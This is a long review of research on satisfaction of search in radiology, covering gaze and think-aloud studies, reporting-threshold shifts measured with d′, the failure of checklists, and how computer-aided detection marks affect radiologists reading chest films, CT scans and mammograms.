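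The severity of the first fracture offers another test of the idea of satisfaction. If a major fracture satisfies readers more than a minor one, they should leave more of the remaining film unsearched. Adamo and colleagues report the reverse. When the first fracture was of great clinical importance, the misses could consist entirely of recognition and decision errors, meaning readers had looked at every fracture they missed, though the serious injury may well have preoccupied them.

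After results like these, early stopping lost most of its support in radiology. Hollingworth and colleagues report that Kundel and Nodine, whose group had recorded the shorter reading times in 1995, came to attribute satisfaction of search mainly to failures of recognition rather than to scanning or early stopping. Later laboratory experiments gave early stopping new support, but through the 2000s the main question about chest films and fractures was what went wrong after the reader looked.

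### Readers who spoke their thoughts

Dwell time alone can't distinguish a decision error from a failure to recognise the abnormality. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum's group therefore asked 20 readers to say aloud what they were attending to as they searched 58 chest films. If a reader mentioned a shadow at the edge of the heart and dismissed it as normal, the researchers could call the miss a decision error. If the reader never mentioned the shadow, they had probably not recognised it as something to decide about.

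According to Adamo and colleagues, sorting the misses this way left fewer decision errors than a single dwell-time cut-off would have indicated, and recognition failures became the more likely explanation. This helps explain the 9-second looks in the 1998 experiment. A reader can look at a region for a long time without ever recognizing the abnormality in it as suspicious, and the dwell-time rule wrongly counts that miss as a decision error.

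The spoken method has the opposite bias and tends to undercount decision errors, because readers move their eyes too quickly to describe every look. A radiologist who considers a spot for half a second and rejects it may never mention it, and an experienced one may reject many spots without being able to report a decision. The researcher would then count a rapid decision as a failure of recognition. Since dwell time tends to overcount decision errors, their true share probably lies between the two methods' estimates. The shift toward recognition errors is believable, but neither method gives a reliable figure for their share.

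Speaking also reduced satisfaction of search, the effect the researchers were trying to measure. In a later paper, *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006), the Iowa group called this "unexpected protection". It complicates the result about error types, because if talking prevented some misses, the remaining ones may not be typical of those made by silent readers. For instance, having to name each part of the film might keep readers from overlooking regions or dismissing things carelessly, but do little to help them recognise a lesion. Recognition errors would then make up a larger share of misses simply because the other errors had become rarer.

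Saying the first finding aloud helped, which is some evidence against the simplest version of resource depletion. If a first find leaves the reader short of attention, the extra task of speaking might be expected to make detection worse. Resource depletion could still be the explanation if saying "nodule, right upper lung" aloud relieves the reader of having to remember it. In either case, readers could evidently detect some of these lesions with a nodule present, provided they searched differently.

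The Iowa researchers suspected that each reader had made up an informal checklist to have something to say. They tested a formal one with 57 chest films and again used 20 readers. Adamo and colleagues contrast the checklist experiments with searches for a single target, where checklists can help. This suggests that a list was not the main reason talking worked. Talking may have slowed readers down, or made them decide about each region before moving on. It is not obvious how to get that benefit in a busy reading room, where radiologists already dictate reports but usually describe what they have found rather than everything they look at.

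### Contrast studies that drew gaze away

The earlier recordings mostly show readers looking at the lesions they miss. Berbaum and colleagues' 1996 gaze study of abdominal contrast examinations had a different result. The researchers had ten radiologists read contrast studies and plain films to find out whether readers of contrast studies overlook abnormalities outside the bowel or discount them.

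On the contrast studies, the radiologists spent significantly less time on the regions without contrast material than on the same regions of the plain films. Misses on the contrast studies came mainly from faulty scanning, whereas those on the plain films were mainly failures of recognition and decision. Adamo and colleagues include abdominal images among those in which search errors contribute little. That fits the plain-film results but is hard to reconcile with the contrast studies, where Berbaum and colleagues identified reduced scanning as the cause of the effect.

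The researchers used patients whose contrast studies had produced the largest drops in reporting in the earlier detection experiment. This is sensible for finding out what causes a large drop, but it limits how far the result extends, because the proportion of scanning errors could be lower in ordinary contrast studies, where the drop is smaller.

The reduced gaze also doesn't show whether the bright bowel held the radiologists' eyes involuntarily or they chose to concentrate on it. Radiologists can reverse a deliberate choice when reminded, but involuntary capture would probably persist. An AI outline could work in either way, because it is conspicuous and also tells the radiologist that the software flagged this place as important.

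Faulty scanning, in which the reader looks in the wrong place, is different from stopping too early. A radiologist can read a contrast study for as long as a plain film and still miss an abnormality in the liver if they spend most of that time looking at the bowel. Berbaum's group had found no sign of faulty scanning in the gaze times on missed lesions in chest films, but chest films don't contain large bright areas put there to attract the reader's attention.

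### Chest CT

Computed tomography (CT) produces a stack of cross-sectional X-ray images, or slices, which the reader scrolls through. A reader can search a slice only while it is on screen, so researchers can measure how readers distribute their search through the chest without an eye tracker.

In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (2012), Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues reported two experiments on chest CT. In the first, 18 radiology residents and fellows, who are doctors in specialist training, read 70 examinations with and without added nodules. Half the examinations had subtle native abnormalities of various kinds. For the second, the researchers replaced many of the examinations to include more conspicuous native abnormalities, and another 14 residents and fellows read the new set.

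In one case the nodule was visible on slices 121 to 127 and the test abnormality, a widened aorta, on slices 67 to 99, so the reader could not have both on the screen at once. But on a chest film, someone examining a nodule still sees the rest of the chest in peripheral vision, where a large abnormality may draw their gaze.

Readers missed more native abnormalities when nodules were present, and they spent less time on slice ranges with no abnormality. Hollingworth and colleagues report that readers spent on average 9 seconds longer on the slices with a nodule than on the same slices without it, and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices. Total time fell by about 3 seconds, which was not significant.

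The slice times show that readers took about as long with the nodule present as without it but narrowed their search, giving time to the nodule that they would otherwise have spent on the rest of the chest. Total reading times alone would have suggested that the nodule made no difference to the search, and equal totals could have concealed the same shift in 1991. Readers did not stop as soon as they found something, since the total would then have fallen well below that for the same examination without the nodule.

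Hollingworth and colleagues nevertheless count the CT result as consistent with premature termination, because readers gave the other slices less time than they would have without the nodule. The disagreement is partly about what "stopping early" means. A reader who spends 9 seconds of the usual reading time on a nodule will have examined less of the scan when that time runs out, and so stops at the normal time but too soon for the work remaining. "Narrowing" seems the more accurate word for the CT readings, since most of the time lost from the other slices was spent on the nodule slices. Telling radiologists not to stop after the first find would do little for readers who already continue, but giving them more time for an examination with a finding might help.

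A short time on abnormality-free slices indicates a less thorough search in general, but it doesn't prove that the reader passed too quickly over the slices with the missed lesion. Time on a slice is also only a rough measure of how well the reader searched it. The researchers illustrated the nodule with lung display settings and the widened aorta with settings suited to the soft tissue in the middle of the chest. A reader who has just found a nodule might keep the lung settings and scroll past the aorta at a normal speed without looking at it properly. Hollingworth and colleagues caution that a sample made up mainly of trainees may have contributed to the pattern, and more experienced radiologists might have a firmer routine for checking every organ after a find.

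The researchers compared the CT effect to the one in contrast studies and described both as "induced visual neglect". When nodules were present, readers missed more native abnormalities but also made fewer false reports, and their ROC area did not change. Berbaum and colleagues took this shift toward stricter reporting as a sign of less searching, since a reader who examines fewer places will report fewer real abnormalities and fewer false ones. The same pattern would appear if the readers had looked just as carefully but become more reluctant to report what they saw.

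## From failing to see a lesion to reluctance to report it

A radiologist who has just reported a nodule may notice a doubtful shadow beside the heart but not report it, even though they would have reported the same shadow if it had been the only finding on the film. Researchers had considered this possibility before the Iowa experiments. *Satisfaction of Search in Radiology* cites a 1977 paper by Swensson, Hessel and Herman whose title gives two possible causes of radiologists' omissions, "faulty search or stringent reporting criteria".

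### How false reports separate the two

Suppose that on films without a nodule, a group of radiologists reports 70% of the fractures and wrongly reports a fracture on 20% of the films that have no fracture. When the films also show a nodule, the same radiologists report only 55% of the fractures. Whether they have become worse at telling fractured from intact bone depends on how their rate of false reports changed.

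A measure called d-prime (d′) combines the two rates. Like the de of the 1990 experiment, it is the distance between the averages of the two bell curves of evidence, but it assumes that the curves are equally wide. The distance is measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's width). The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-report rate), where the hit rate is the sensitivity and z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve.

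When films have no nodule, the readers' false-report rate is 20%, so their threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the average for normal films. Their hit rate is 70%, so the same threshold is 0.52 standard deviations below the average for fractures. The two averages are therefore 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.36 standard deviations apart.

| Films | Hits | False reports | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
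| Without a nodule | 70% | 20% | 0.52 + 0.84 | 1.36 |
| With a nodule, if false reports halve | 55% | 10% | 0.13 + 1.28 | 1.41 |
| With a nodule, if false reports stay the same | 55% | 20% | 0.13 + 0.84 | 0.97 |

If false reports halve, the readers have only become stricter and still discriminate about as well as before, but if false reports stay at 20%, the readers' discrimination has fallen.

### The 2015 experiment

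Berbaum and colleagues repeated the added-nodule experiment in 2015 with digital images, 15 years after their last replication on film. Twenty radiologists, 18 of them residents or fellows, read 64 chest images twice, once with a simulated nodule and once without. About half the images had another abnormality, such as a collapsed lung, a broken rib or a gallstone.

The nodule made no difference to accuracy on these other abnormalities (P = .93). At a fixed false-report rate of 10%, readers found 32.9% of them when the nodule was absent and 32.6% when it was present. But readers were significantly less willing to report these abnormalities when the nodule was present (P < .001). They spent about as long on each image either way (P = .58).

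To measure willingness to report, the researchers took the midpoint of two hit rates, one counting only the most confident reports and the other counting every report. This midpoint fell from 35% without the nodule to 29% with it. The equivalent figure for false reports of anything other than a nodule fell from 11.5% to 7.5%. These midpoints give a d′ of about 0.80 without the nodule and 0.89 with it. This is only a rough check, because the rates are averages over readers and thresholds, but it shows no sign of a loss.

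A P value of .93 doesn't prove that accuracy stayed the same. The difference and its P value imply a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points either way on the hit rate, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

The evidence that readers saw the other abnormalities and held back is also weaker than the P values suggest. Readers could record an abnormality with as little as 10% confidence, yet the hit rate that counts every report, however doubtful, fell from 47% to 40%. A reader who was unsure about a shadow could have recorded it at 10%, so those who recorded nothing had either dismissed it altogether or never noticed it.

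Berbaum and colleagues argue that readers had not searched less, because inspection times were equal. But readers can spend more of their time on the nodule without changing the total much, as they did in the CT experiment, so a narrower search could explain some of the apparent reluctance in 2015. Gaze recordings of the same readings would help to distinguish reluctance from narrower search.

### A second look at the film studies

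The Iowa group also reanalysed its film experiments of 1990 and 2000 with similar methods. It again found a loss of accuracy (P < .01), but also a shift toward stricter reporting (P < .01) that it had not recognised at the time.

The rates at different confidence levels suggest how both could be true. Among the most confident reports, hits fell from 44% to 39% when the nodule was present, while false reports rose from 4% to 5%, a difference well within chance. That looks like a loss of discrimination. Across all reports, hits fell from 60% to 52% and false reports from 33% to 25%, which a stricter threshold would explain. On film, the nodule therefore seems to have made readers sure of real abnormalities less often and less willing to mention doubtful ones.

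Adamo and colleagues define a Type I effect as a fall in hits with no change in false reports, and a Type II effect as a fall in both because the reader has become more reluctant to report anything. These labels are unrelated to the Type I and Type II errors of statistics. They class the film studies as primarily Type I and the later digital ones as Type II. This classification fairly summarizes the main difference but leaves out the threshold shift that the reanalysis found on film.

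The labels describe the results and not the cause, since a narrower search can also produce a Type II pattern.

### Tired readers

*The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2017) replicated the finding that had overturned 25 years of results. The researchers tested 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day, again with 64 chest images. Hits and false reports both fell when the nodule was present, and they concluded that the effect was again a threshold shift.

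| Experiment | Hits without nodule | Hits with nodule | False reports without nodule | False reports with nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film studies of 1990 and 2000, reanalysed | 52% | 45% | 18.5% | 15% |
| Berbaum and colleagues, 2015 | 35% | 29% | 11.5% | 7.5% |
| Krupinski and colleagues, 2017 | 39% | 33% | 10% | 5% |

All the rates in the table are midpoints of the kind used in 2015. The hit rate falls by about 6 or 7 percentage points each time, so the change since the film era looks smaller than the labels suggest. However, midpoints can hide a loss of accuracy, as they do for the film studies.

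The evidence on fatigue itself is weaker. Krupinski and colleagues suggest that fatigue adds to satisfaction of search without changing its nature, and that it reduces hits more than false reports. But according to *Does fatigue have any impact on satisfaction of search? (2017)*, a conference paper from the same project, the team tested only tired readers and compared them with rested readers from an earlier study. The tired readers' hit rates were slightly higher than those of the 2015 readers, so comparing those two groups provides no evidence that fatigue lowered hits. The groups were also made up of different radiologists, which could easily hide or create an effect of fatigue.

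The threshold shift may not be limited to chest images. In the same conference paper, Krupinski, Schartz and colleagues (2017) mention a fracture study that found the same shift, though tired readers also spent less time on those images. Experiments with computer prompts have also found stricter reporting.

### Why the effect might have changed

Berbaum and colleagues said in 2015 that the nature of satisfaction of search in chest radiography had changed, and that it was not clear why. They pointed to changes in how radiologists train and work. Digital images had replaced film. CT and MRI had improved and had often become a patient's first examination, so radiologists in training had reason to concentrate on them more than on chest radiographs.

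It is unclear why any of this would make radiologists reluctant to report abnormalities rather than less accurate. One guess is that a radiologist who reports a nodule today expects the patient to have a CT scan, which will show most other abnormalities more clearly, and so sees less need to mention a doubtful one. That could explain stricter reporting after a nodule in particular, but not why the old loss of accuracy disappeared, if it did.

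The shift may also have a more mundane explanation. The 2015 experiment used new images as well as new readers, and its midpoint hit rate without a nodule was only 35%, compared with 52% in the film studies. Harder abnormalities or less experienced readers could account for some of that gap. If many of the abnormalities were so faint that readers rarely found them under any conditions, the nodule could not have reduced accuracy as much. Having current radiologists read digitised copies of the original films would show whether the readers or the images account for the change. In a 2021 review of the field, Adamo and colleagues still regarded the shift as unexplained, though they noted that viewing time did not seem to be responsible.

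### Changing the order of report

If finding one abnormality makes radiologists neglect or discount later ones, they might do better by reporting the easily neglected parts of an image first. A 2005 study by the Iowa group tested whether the order of reporting could prevent satisfaction of search in abdominal contrast studies.

These examinations are a sensible place to try it because the group's 1996 gaze study had traced the abnormalities missed in them to reduced scanning of the regions without contrast material. A radiologist who must report on the bones and kidneys before the bowel has to look at them before answering the main question. This should help if radiologists neglect those regions because they already have their answer, but it should help less if the bright bowel draws their eyes regardless of the reporting order.

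Changing the order of reporting is less promising as a remedy for reluctance. Reporting the bones first would protect a rib fracture from a nodule's influence only if the radiologist had not yet noticed the nodule, and radiologists can notice an obvious nodule in the first second. A fixed reporting order would also not stop the radiologist from seeing an AI outline that is on the screen from the start.

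### The printed checklist

In the 2006 checklist experiment, the researchers gave new readers the chest films from the spoken-thought study and a printed booklet. Each case had a page in the booklet that required a response on the lungs, heart, abdomen, bones and other regions.

With the checklist, readers were no worse at finding native abnormalities when the nodule was present, but they were less accurate overall than the earlier readers, who had described their search aloud. *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* reports an average ROC area of 0.68 with the checklist and 0.75 for the earlier readers (P < .001).

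Satisfaction of search is measured here as the difference in accuracy between films with and without a nodule, so the effect can disappear if accuracy falls on the films without one. This seems to have happened with the 2006 result, which Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, describe as a loss of accuracy that was present even without the nodule. A useful remedy has to raise accuracy on the films with a nodule, and there was no sign that the checklist did this.

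The researchers suspected that the list interfered with the search. Its order differed from the one some readers preferred, and readers had to look away from the image to fill it in. *AuntMinnie's A checklist*, a trade report from 2006, adds that 18 of the 20 radiologists found it tedious and time-consuming. The half who said they would consider using one had a lower ROC area than the others (0.64 against 0.71) and a larger satisfaction of search effect. This may be because weaker readers are more open to help, and the comparison doesn't show that liking the checklist made anyone worse.

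In the 2006 experiment, a list that made radiologists check every part of the film did not raise their accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that they miss abnormalities mainly because they forget to check some parts. But the radiologists kept turning away from the image, which is not how they normally search, so the experiment is a poor test of less intrusive reminders.

### The spoken checklist

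For the 2016 experiment, Berbaum and colleagues had 20 radiologists work through a checklist aloud so that they could keep looking at the image. The researchers also listed 11 alternatives to the standard order, presumably to suit radiologists' own routines. These changes dealt with both main complaints about the booklet.

The reluctance persisted (P < .001). On average, each reader correctly reported 21 of the other abnormalities when the nodule was absent and 17 when it was present. False reports of abnormalities other than nodules fell from 17 to 13.

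Accuracy may also have fallen slightly. The researchers calculated the hit rate at a 10% false-report rate in four ways, and it was 3 to 5 percentage points lower with the nodule each time. Only one of the differences was significant (P = .03), and the four results aren't independent because they use the same readings. Still, a loss of that size is within the margin of the 2015 experiment, and the digital studies as a whole don't rule out a small loss of accuracy alongside the stricter threshold.

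The researchers also counted reports at each phase of the search. Correct reports based on the reader's overall impression of the image fell from about 7 to 6 (P = .006). A checklist can do little about these reports, because they don't depend on going through it. Correct reports prompted by a checklist item fell from about 10 to 9, which could be chance, while false reports prompted by an item fell from 11 to 8 (P = .006). So the nodule already affected what readers reported from their overall impression, and when they went through the regions one by one, they mostly became more cautious about false findings.

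The spoken checklist's failure fits well with a stricter threshold for reporting. A checklist specifies where to look but not how much evidence to require, so a radiologist can say "bones", look at a faint fracture and decide not to report it. The failure fits less well with early stopping, since the readers were still working through the image after seeing the nodule. They could, however, have given each region only a token look, which a checklist would not prevent.

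Free description helped in 2000, but a spoken list did not help in 2016, and this difference is harder to explain. Speaking alone is evidently not enough. After the 2006 experiment, the researchers had proposed that free description works because it follows the reader's own strategy, which an imposed list disrupts. The experiments also used different images, and the effect on film included lower accuracy, while the loss on digital images was much smaller or absent. Talking freely may have helped readers recognise abnormalities without making them more willing to report doubtful ones.

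A remedy for reluctance would have to lower the reader's threshold for reporting, which would bring back false reports. Suppose 1,000 patients have a nodule on their chest film, and 100 of them also have another abnormality. At the midpoint rates from 2015, readers who returned to the looser threshold would report about 6 more of those abnormalities but also make about 36 more false reports. That could be worthwhile if the abnormalities are collapsed lungs, but probably not if they are old rib fractures.

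## Computer marks tested as the first finding

Checklists had not stopped radiologists from missing or failing to report other abnormalities when a nodule is present. In 2007 the Iowa group tested a computer mark on the nodule, which they thought might reduce satisfaction of search. Their experiment and several mammogram studies from the same decade also bear on whether a mark can cause the effect. These studies used simulated marks or programs much weaker than current ones, so their numbers may not hold for current programs.

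### How a mark compares with a found abnormality

A mark is easy to see, so it draws the gaze much as an obvious abnormality does. The reader also has to decide whether the software is right, and the mark stays in view during the rest of the search. Radiologists respond even to wrong marks. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) compared the reports that 50 British readers made on the same cancer cases with and without software. Where the software had marked a spot that wasn't cancer, readers who could see the mark were 12 percentage points more likely to note the spot in their report and 5 points more likely to rate it as suspicious.

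But a reader who looks at a mark hasn't found anything yet, so they have less reason to feel that the search has succeeded. The mark may be false, and there may be several on one image. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) cite figures showing that R2 ImageChecker, a mammography program of the time, marked around 90% of cancers but placed an average of 2.06 marks on each case.

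A program like this would place about 2,060 marks on the mammograms of 1,000 women. If 5 of those women had cancer, fewer than 1 in 200 marks would be on a cancer, even if the program marked each cancer it detected on both views of the breast. Radiologists therefore reject most marks, and the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which they rejected 97.4%. A radiologist who expects nearly every mark to be false has little reason to treat one as a finding.

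Patterson and Kunar (2024) point out in *The message matters* that a mark laid over a mammogram also covers breast tissue and may disturb the overall impression that helps readers detect cancer. But a mark that stays on the screen saves the reader from remembering where the suspicious spot was. If satisfaction of search comes from holding the first find in memory, a mark should do less harm than a first find the reader makes unaided.

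### What each explanation predicts

If a mark acts as a first finding, it can reduce detection only of unmarked lesions elsewhere in the same image. Readers should then do as well on images with no marks as they do without the software. If readers instead take the absence of a mark as a sign that no lesion is present, they should miss more lesions on mark-free images too. The loss could even be largest there, because readers may assume the whole examination is normal.

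Rejected marks provide a further test. A radiologist who dismisses a marked spot as a blood vessel has not found an abnormality and has no reason to feel satisfied, but has still spent time and attention on it. If rejected marks also make readers miss other lesions, distraction alone must be enough to do harm. The table gives the predictions for an unmarked lesion, compared with reading the same image without software.

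| Marks on the image | If a mark acts as a first find | If a mark only distracts | If a missing mark is an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One elsewhere, which the reader accepts | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| One elsewhere, which the reader rejects | No change | Worse | Worse |
| None | No change | No change | Worse |

Images with an accepted mark can distinguish between the explanations only if the unmarked lesion is a type the software doesn't look for. In that case, the last column no longer applies.

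The old programs left enough images unmarked for researchers to test them. In the mammograms used for *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, 36% of cases had no marks.

### Marks that always pointed to the nodule

In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) had 16 readers interpret 57 chest films twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half the films had native abnormalities of various kinds. The researchers simulated the software's marks, placing one on each added nodule and no false ones.

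The mark was a white dot on a small copy of the film printed on the response sheet. Readers were told to review the marked place on the film, tick a box to accept or reject the mark, and then continue describing other abnormal features. Those who followed these instructions assessed the nodule before listing anything else, though they may have noticed another abnormality earlier. Most clinical software controls this order less strictly.

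The marks did help with the nodules. Readers reported 49 of them, compared with 43 in an earlier experiment without marks (P < .01). These are presumably averages per reader out of 57 nodules, or about 86% and 75%. If so, the average reader did not report eight nodules that the computer had correctly marked.

Even with the marks, readers still detected the native abnormalities less accurately when the nodule was present. The ROC area for these abnormalities was 0.68 on films without the nodule and 0.65 on films with it. The test was one-tailed (P < .05), so the drop is weak evidence by itself, but it is in the same direction as the group's earlier results on film.

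The drop was not significantly different in size from the one in the earlier experiment (P = .52). The two could still differ, because the comparison was between small groups of different readers and could miss a sizeable difference. For example, the marks led readers to report more nodules, which should make the drop slightly larger if it occurs only when the reader has found the nodule. Reporting 49 nodules instead of 43 would increase a drop of 0.03 by about 0.004, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

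Readers were also stricter about reporting native abnormalities than readers in earlier experiments without marks, although the difference was borderline (P = .052). Berbaum and colleagues suggest that the readers shown marks may have searched less for these abnormalities. Alternatively, they may have searched just as much but wanted more evidence before reporting one, as with the threshold shifts that the group later found without marks.

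The main limit of the experiment is that the mark and the nodule always appeared together, so the nodule could have caused the whole drop in accuracy. Testing the mark by itself would have required films with a false mark on normal lung. If readers missed as many native abnormalities on films with a false mark as on films with a marked nodule, the mark would be enough to cause the effect. The 2007 result supports a narrower conclusion, that even a perfect mark doesn't eliminate satisfaction of search.

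The design does have one advantage over the mammogram studies, which is that the drop is unlikely to come from readers taking an unmarked area to be normal. The instructions described the dot as the location of a possible lung nodule, so readers had no reason to think that a rib without a dot was intact.

### Marked nodules on chest CT

In *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (2013), Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues reversed the roles of the abnormalities, making nodules the test abnormalities and using various other kinds as the added abnormalities. Fifteen residents and fellows read 51 chest CT examinations, 24 with subtle nodules and 27 with none. They read them with and without the added abnormalities, in mixed order.

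This first experiment showed no satisfaction of search, as readers were no worse at detecting nodules when other abnormalities were present. The researchers then invited the readers back for two more sessions. In one, they saw the examinations with other abnormalities again, this time with simulated marks on the nodules. In the other, they saw only the examinations without other abnormalities, so they could concentrate on nodules.

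Nodule detection improved substantially in both sessions. The marks also shortened the time readers took to find the other, unmarked abnormalities, and readers were no worse at detecting them.

This partly contrasts with the 2007 chest film result, in which readers were less accurate on native abnormalities when a marked nodule was present. That comparison changed the nodule and the mark together. Schartz and colleagues compared readings of the same abnormalities with and without marks, which comes closer to isolating the mark's effect. They found no loss of accuracy, which is evidence against marks acting as first finds, at least on CT.

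There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The readers had seen the examinations before, so familiarity could have helped them find the other abnormalities faster and hidden a harmful effect of the marks. At most 24 of the examinations had a marked nodule, so a small harmful effect would have been hard to detect. The other abnormalities may also have been so easy to see that a mark elsewhere had little effect on whether readers found them, as Samuel's group found for obvious abnormalities on chest images.

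Schartz and colleagues suggest that the first experiment showed no satisfaction of search because nodule detection was already poor without other abnormalities. If readers miss most subtle nodules on otherwise normal scans, adding another abnormality can't reduce detection much further. Readers did much better on the same kind of examination in the session limited to nodules, when they expected nothing else, so having to look for everything seems to have reduced detection more than any particular abnormality on the scan did.

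On CT, a reader who trusts the marks doesn't have to search every slice for nodules and can turn to the rest of the chest sooner, which may be why readers found the other abnormalities faster. In Berbaum and colleagues' earlier CT experiments, unmarked nodules had the opposite effect, taking time away from the other slices. Marks could therefore distract readers on a single film but help them on a large stack of images.

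### Mammograms with missing and false marks

Real software misses lesions and marks normal tissue. *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001) varied both kinds of error. Seven radiologists read mammograms from 85 positive and 35 negative cases, which included 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications. They used five display modes, one of which had no marks. In the other four, the software marked either 90% or 50% of the lesions and placed either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

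The most accurate setting, which marked 90% of lesions and made 0.5 false marks per image, significantly improved the radiologists' performance. Their performance fell as the marks became less accurate. Detection of masses was impaired more by false marks, and detection of microcalcifications more by missing marks. This may be because microcalcifications are too small to notice easily without a mark, while masses resemble the patches of normal tissue that are falsely marked.

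With less accurate marks, radiologists also missed more of the lesions in unmarked areas (P < .05). The trends were the same for all seven. Sensible trust in the software doesn't easily explain this, because a missing mark is much weaker evidence of normal tissue when a program marks only half the lesions than when it marks 90%, so readers should search unmarked areas more carefully. However, they may not have known how accurate each setting was, or may have been slow to adjust.

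In a companion study, *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002), one radiologist ignored every marked region and reported suspicious spots only in unmarked areas. The images had the same numbers of masses and clusters as in the 2001 study, and the marks had the same four accuracy settings. The radiologist detected 76% of the lesions when the images had no marks, and between 43% and 60% of the unmarked lesions when they did.

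That drop probably overstates the harm, because programs tend to leave the faintest lesions unmarked. Suppose a radiologist without help would detect 92% of the easier half of the lesions and 60% of the harder half, or 76% overall. If the software marked only the easier half, the radiologist would detect 60% of the unmarked lesions even if the marks had no effect. The rates at the 90% setting are also imprecise, because only about 10 of the 95 lesions would have been unmarked.

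The comparison between settings with few and many false marks is more convincing. Radiologists detected significantly fewer lesions in unmarked areas when the number of false marks rose from 0.5 to 2 per image. Adding false marks needn't change which lesions are unmarked, so the radiologists were probably searching for the same lesions with more marks around them. Trust in unmarked areas doesn't explain the drop, because a program that marks more normal tissue without finding more lesions gives radiologists no better reason to trust the areas it leaves unmarked.

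The radiologist was ignoring the marks, so they can't have provided the satisfaction of finding something. The result fits the prediction that a mark only has to distract to have an effect. But it comes from one radiologist doing an unusual task. To report only in unmarked areas, the radiologist had to check whether each suspicious spot was inside a marked region, which radiologists don't do in ordinary work.

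### Cancers that the software missed

The 2004 study by Alberdi's group allows the most direct comparison of unmarked images with images marked in the wrong place. It followed a British trial of R2 ImageChecker in which 50 readers interpreted 180 cases with and without the software. On average, the marks did not significantly change the share of cancers or normal cases that readers judged correctly. The trial included too few cancers missed by the software to show how readers dealt with them, so Alberdi and colleagues put together a new set of 60 cases with many more of these missed cancers.

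Half the cases in the new set were cancers. The software had marked 10 of these correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and marked nothing on 9. Twenty readers from the trial could see the marks when deciding whether to recall each woman for further tests. The researchers were surprised by how many cancers these readers missed, so they had another 19 readers review the same cases without marks.

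| Cases | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without software | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% | +5 |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% | +6 |

The largest loss was on cancers in cases with no marks, where there was no mark to act as a first find. This is good evidence that readers took the absence of marks as a sign that there was no cancer. The loss was 13 points when the software marked something else but not the cancer. Those marks could have acted as a first find or distracted readers, but neither is needed to explain the loss, because readers may also have trusted the absence of a mark on the cancer itself.

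Readers with software also did worse on correctly marked cancers, though this difference wasn't significant. None of the explanations predicts it, which raises the possibility that the two groups of readers differed. The researchers couldn't assign readers to groups at random, because they only planned the second group after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with marks were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. (The rest were trained radiographers and breast clinicians.)

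If the 9-point loss on correctly marked cancers reflects a general difference between the groups, subtracting it leaves a loss of about 4 points for cancers with marks elsewhere and 16 for those with no marks. These figures are rough because they depend on ten correctly marked cases, but they support an all-clear effect much more strongly than a first-find effect.

Readers with software also recalled fewer normal cases, so part of the loss came from stricter decisions. On cases with marks in the wrong places, the percentages give a d′ of 1.54 without software and 1.48 with it, so stricter decisions account for nearly all the loss. On mark-free cases, d′ fell from 1.08 to 0.75, which suggests that readers also became worse at telling cancer from normal. With so few cases in each group, the difference between these two results could easily be due to chance.

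Some of the cancers were probably impossible to see. Six experienced readers re-examined the cancer cases after being told where each cancer was, and the researchers used their answers to classify six cancers as undetectable, four of them mark-free. When the researchers excluded these six cancers, readers with software recalled 33% of the mark-free cancers and readers without it recalled 54%. For cancers with marks elsewhere, the figures were 55% and 67%. Both differences were still significant, but the one for mark-free cancers was now based on only five cancers.

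Excluding the six may have been too cautious. The percentages before and after the exclusion imply that readers without software recalled the four mark-free "undetectable" cancers about a third of the time, compared with 12% for mark-free normal cases. Something on those mammograms evidently looked suspicious, though it may not have been the cancer.

This kind of study counts the recall of a woman with cancer as correct even if the reader recalled her for the wrong reason. In their 2008 analysis of the original trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers had not correctly identified the cancer in about 13.5% of their decisions to recall the less obvious cancer cases. Any of these recalls prompted by a false mark would hide some of the harm from misplaced marks, so the loss on those cancers could be larger than 13 points. However, readers in the trial made 196 recalls for the wrong reason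 with the software and 196 without it, so there is no sign that false marks made such recalls more common overall.

The readers' experience with the program probably made the all-clear effect stronger. In each trial set of 60 cases, the mark-free cases included only one or two cancers and 6 to 11 normal cases. In the new set, a third of mark-free cases were cancers, and the researchers hadn't told readers that the software would do worse. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought the marks had been more useful.

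Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) argue in *Automation bias in medical decision making* that relying on the absence of a mark may be reasonable in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer and unmarked cases are nearly always normal. Radiologists have more reason to do this when a program misses fewer cancers, so the habit could be stronger with current software.

The 2008 analysis avoids the problem of different readers because the same people read each case with and without computer marks. The researchers compared readers' marks on paper diagrams with the locations of 82 cancer features in the 45 less obvious cases. When readers used the software, they noted the features it had missed or labelled wrongly 4.7 percentage points less often, and the features it had marked correctly 1.6 points more often. The two effects roughly cancelled, which helps explain why the trial found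 no average benefit.

The loss of about 5 points is much smaller than the 25-point loss in the 2004 study. It's a better guide to the software's effect on those readers, because differences between groups can't account for it and the program missed a more typical share of cancers. But the analysis combined features on mark-free images with those on images marked elsewhere, so it can't separate readers' trust in the absence of a mark from a first-find effect.

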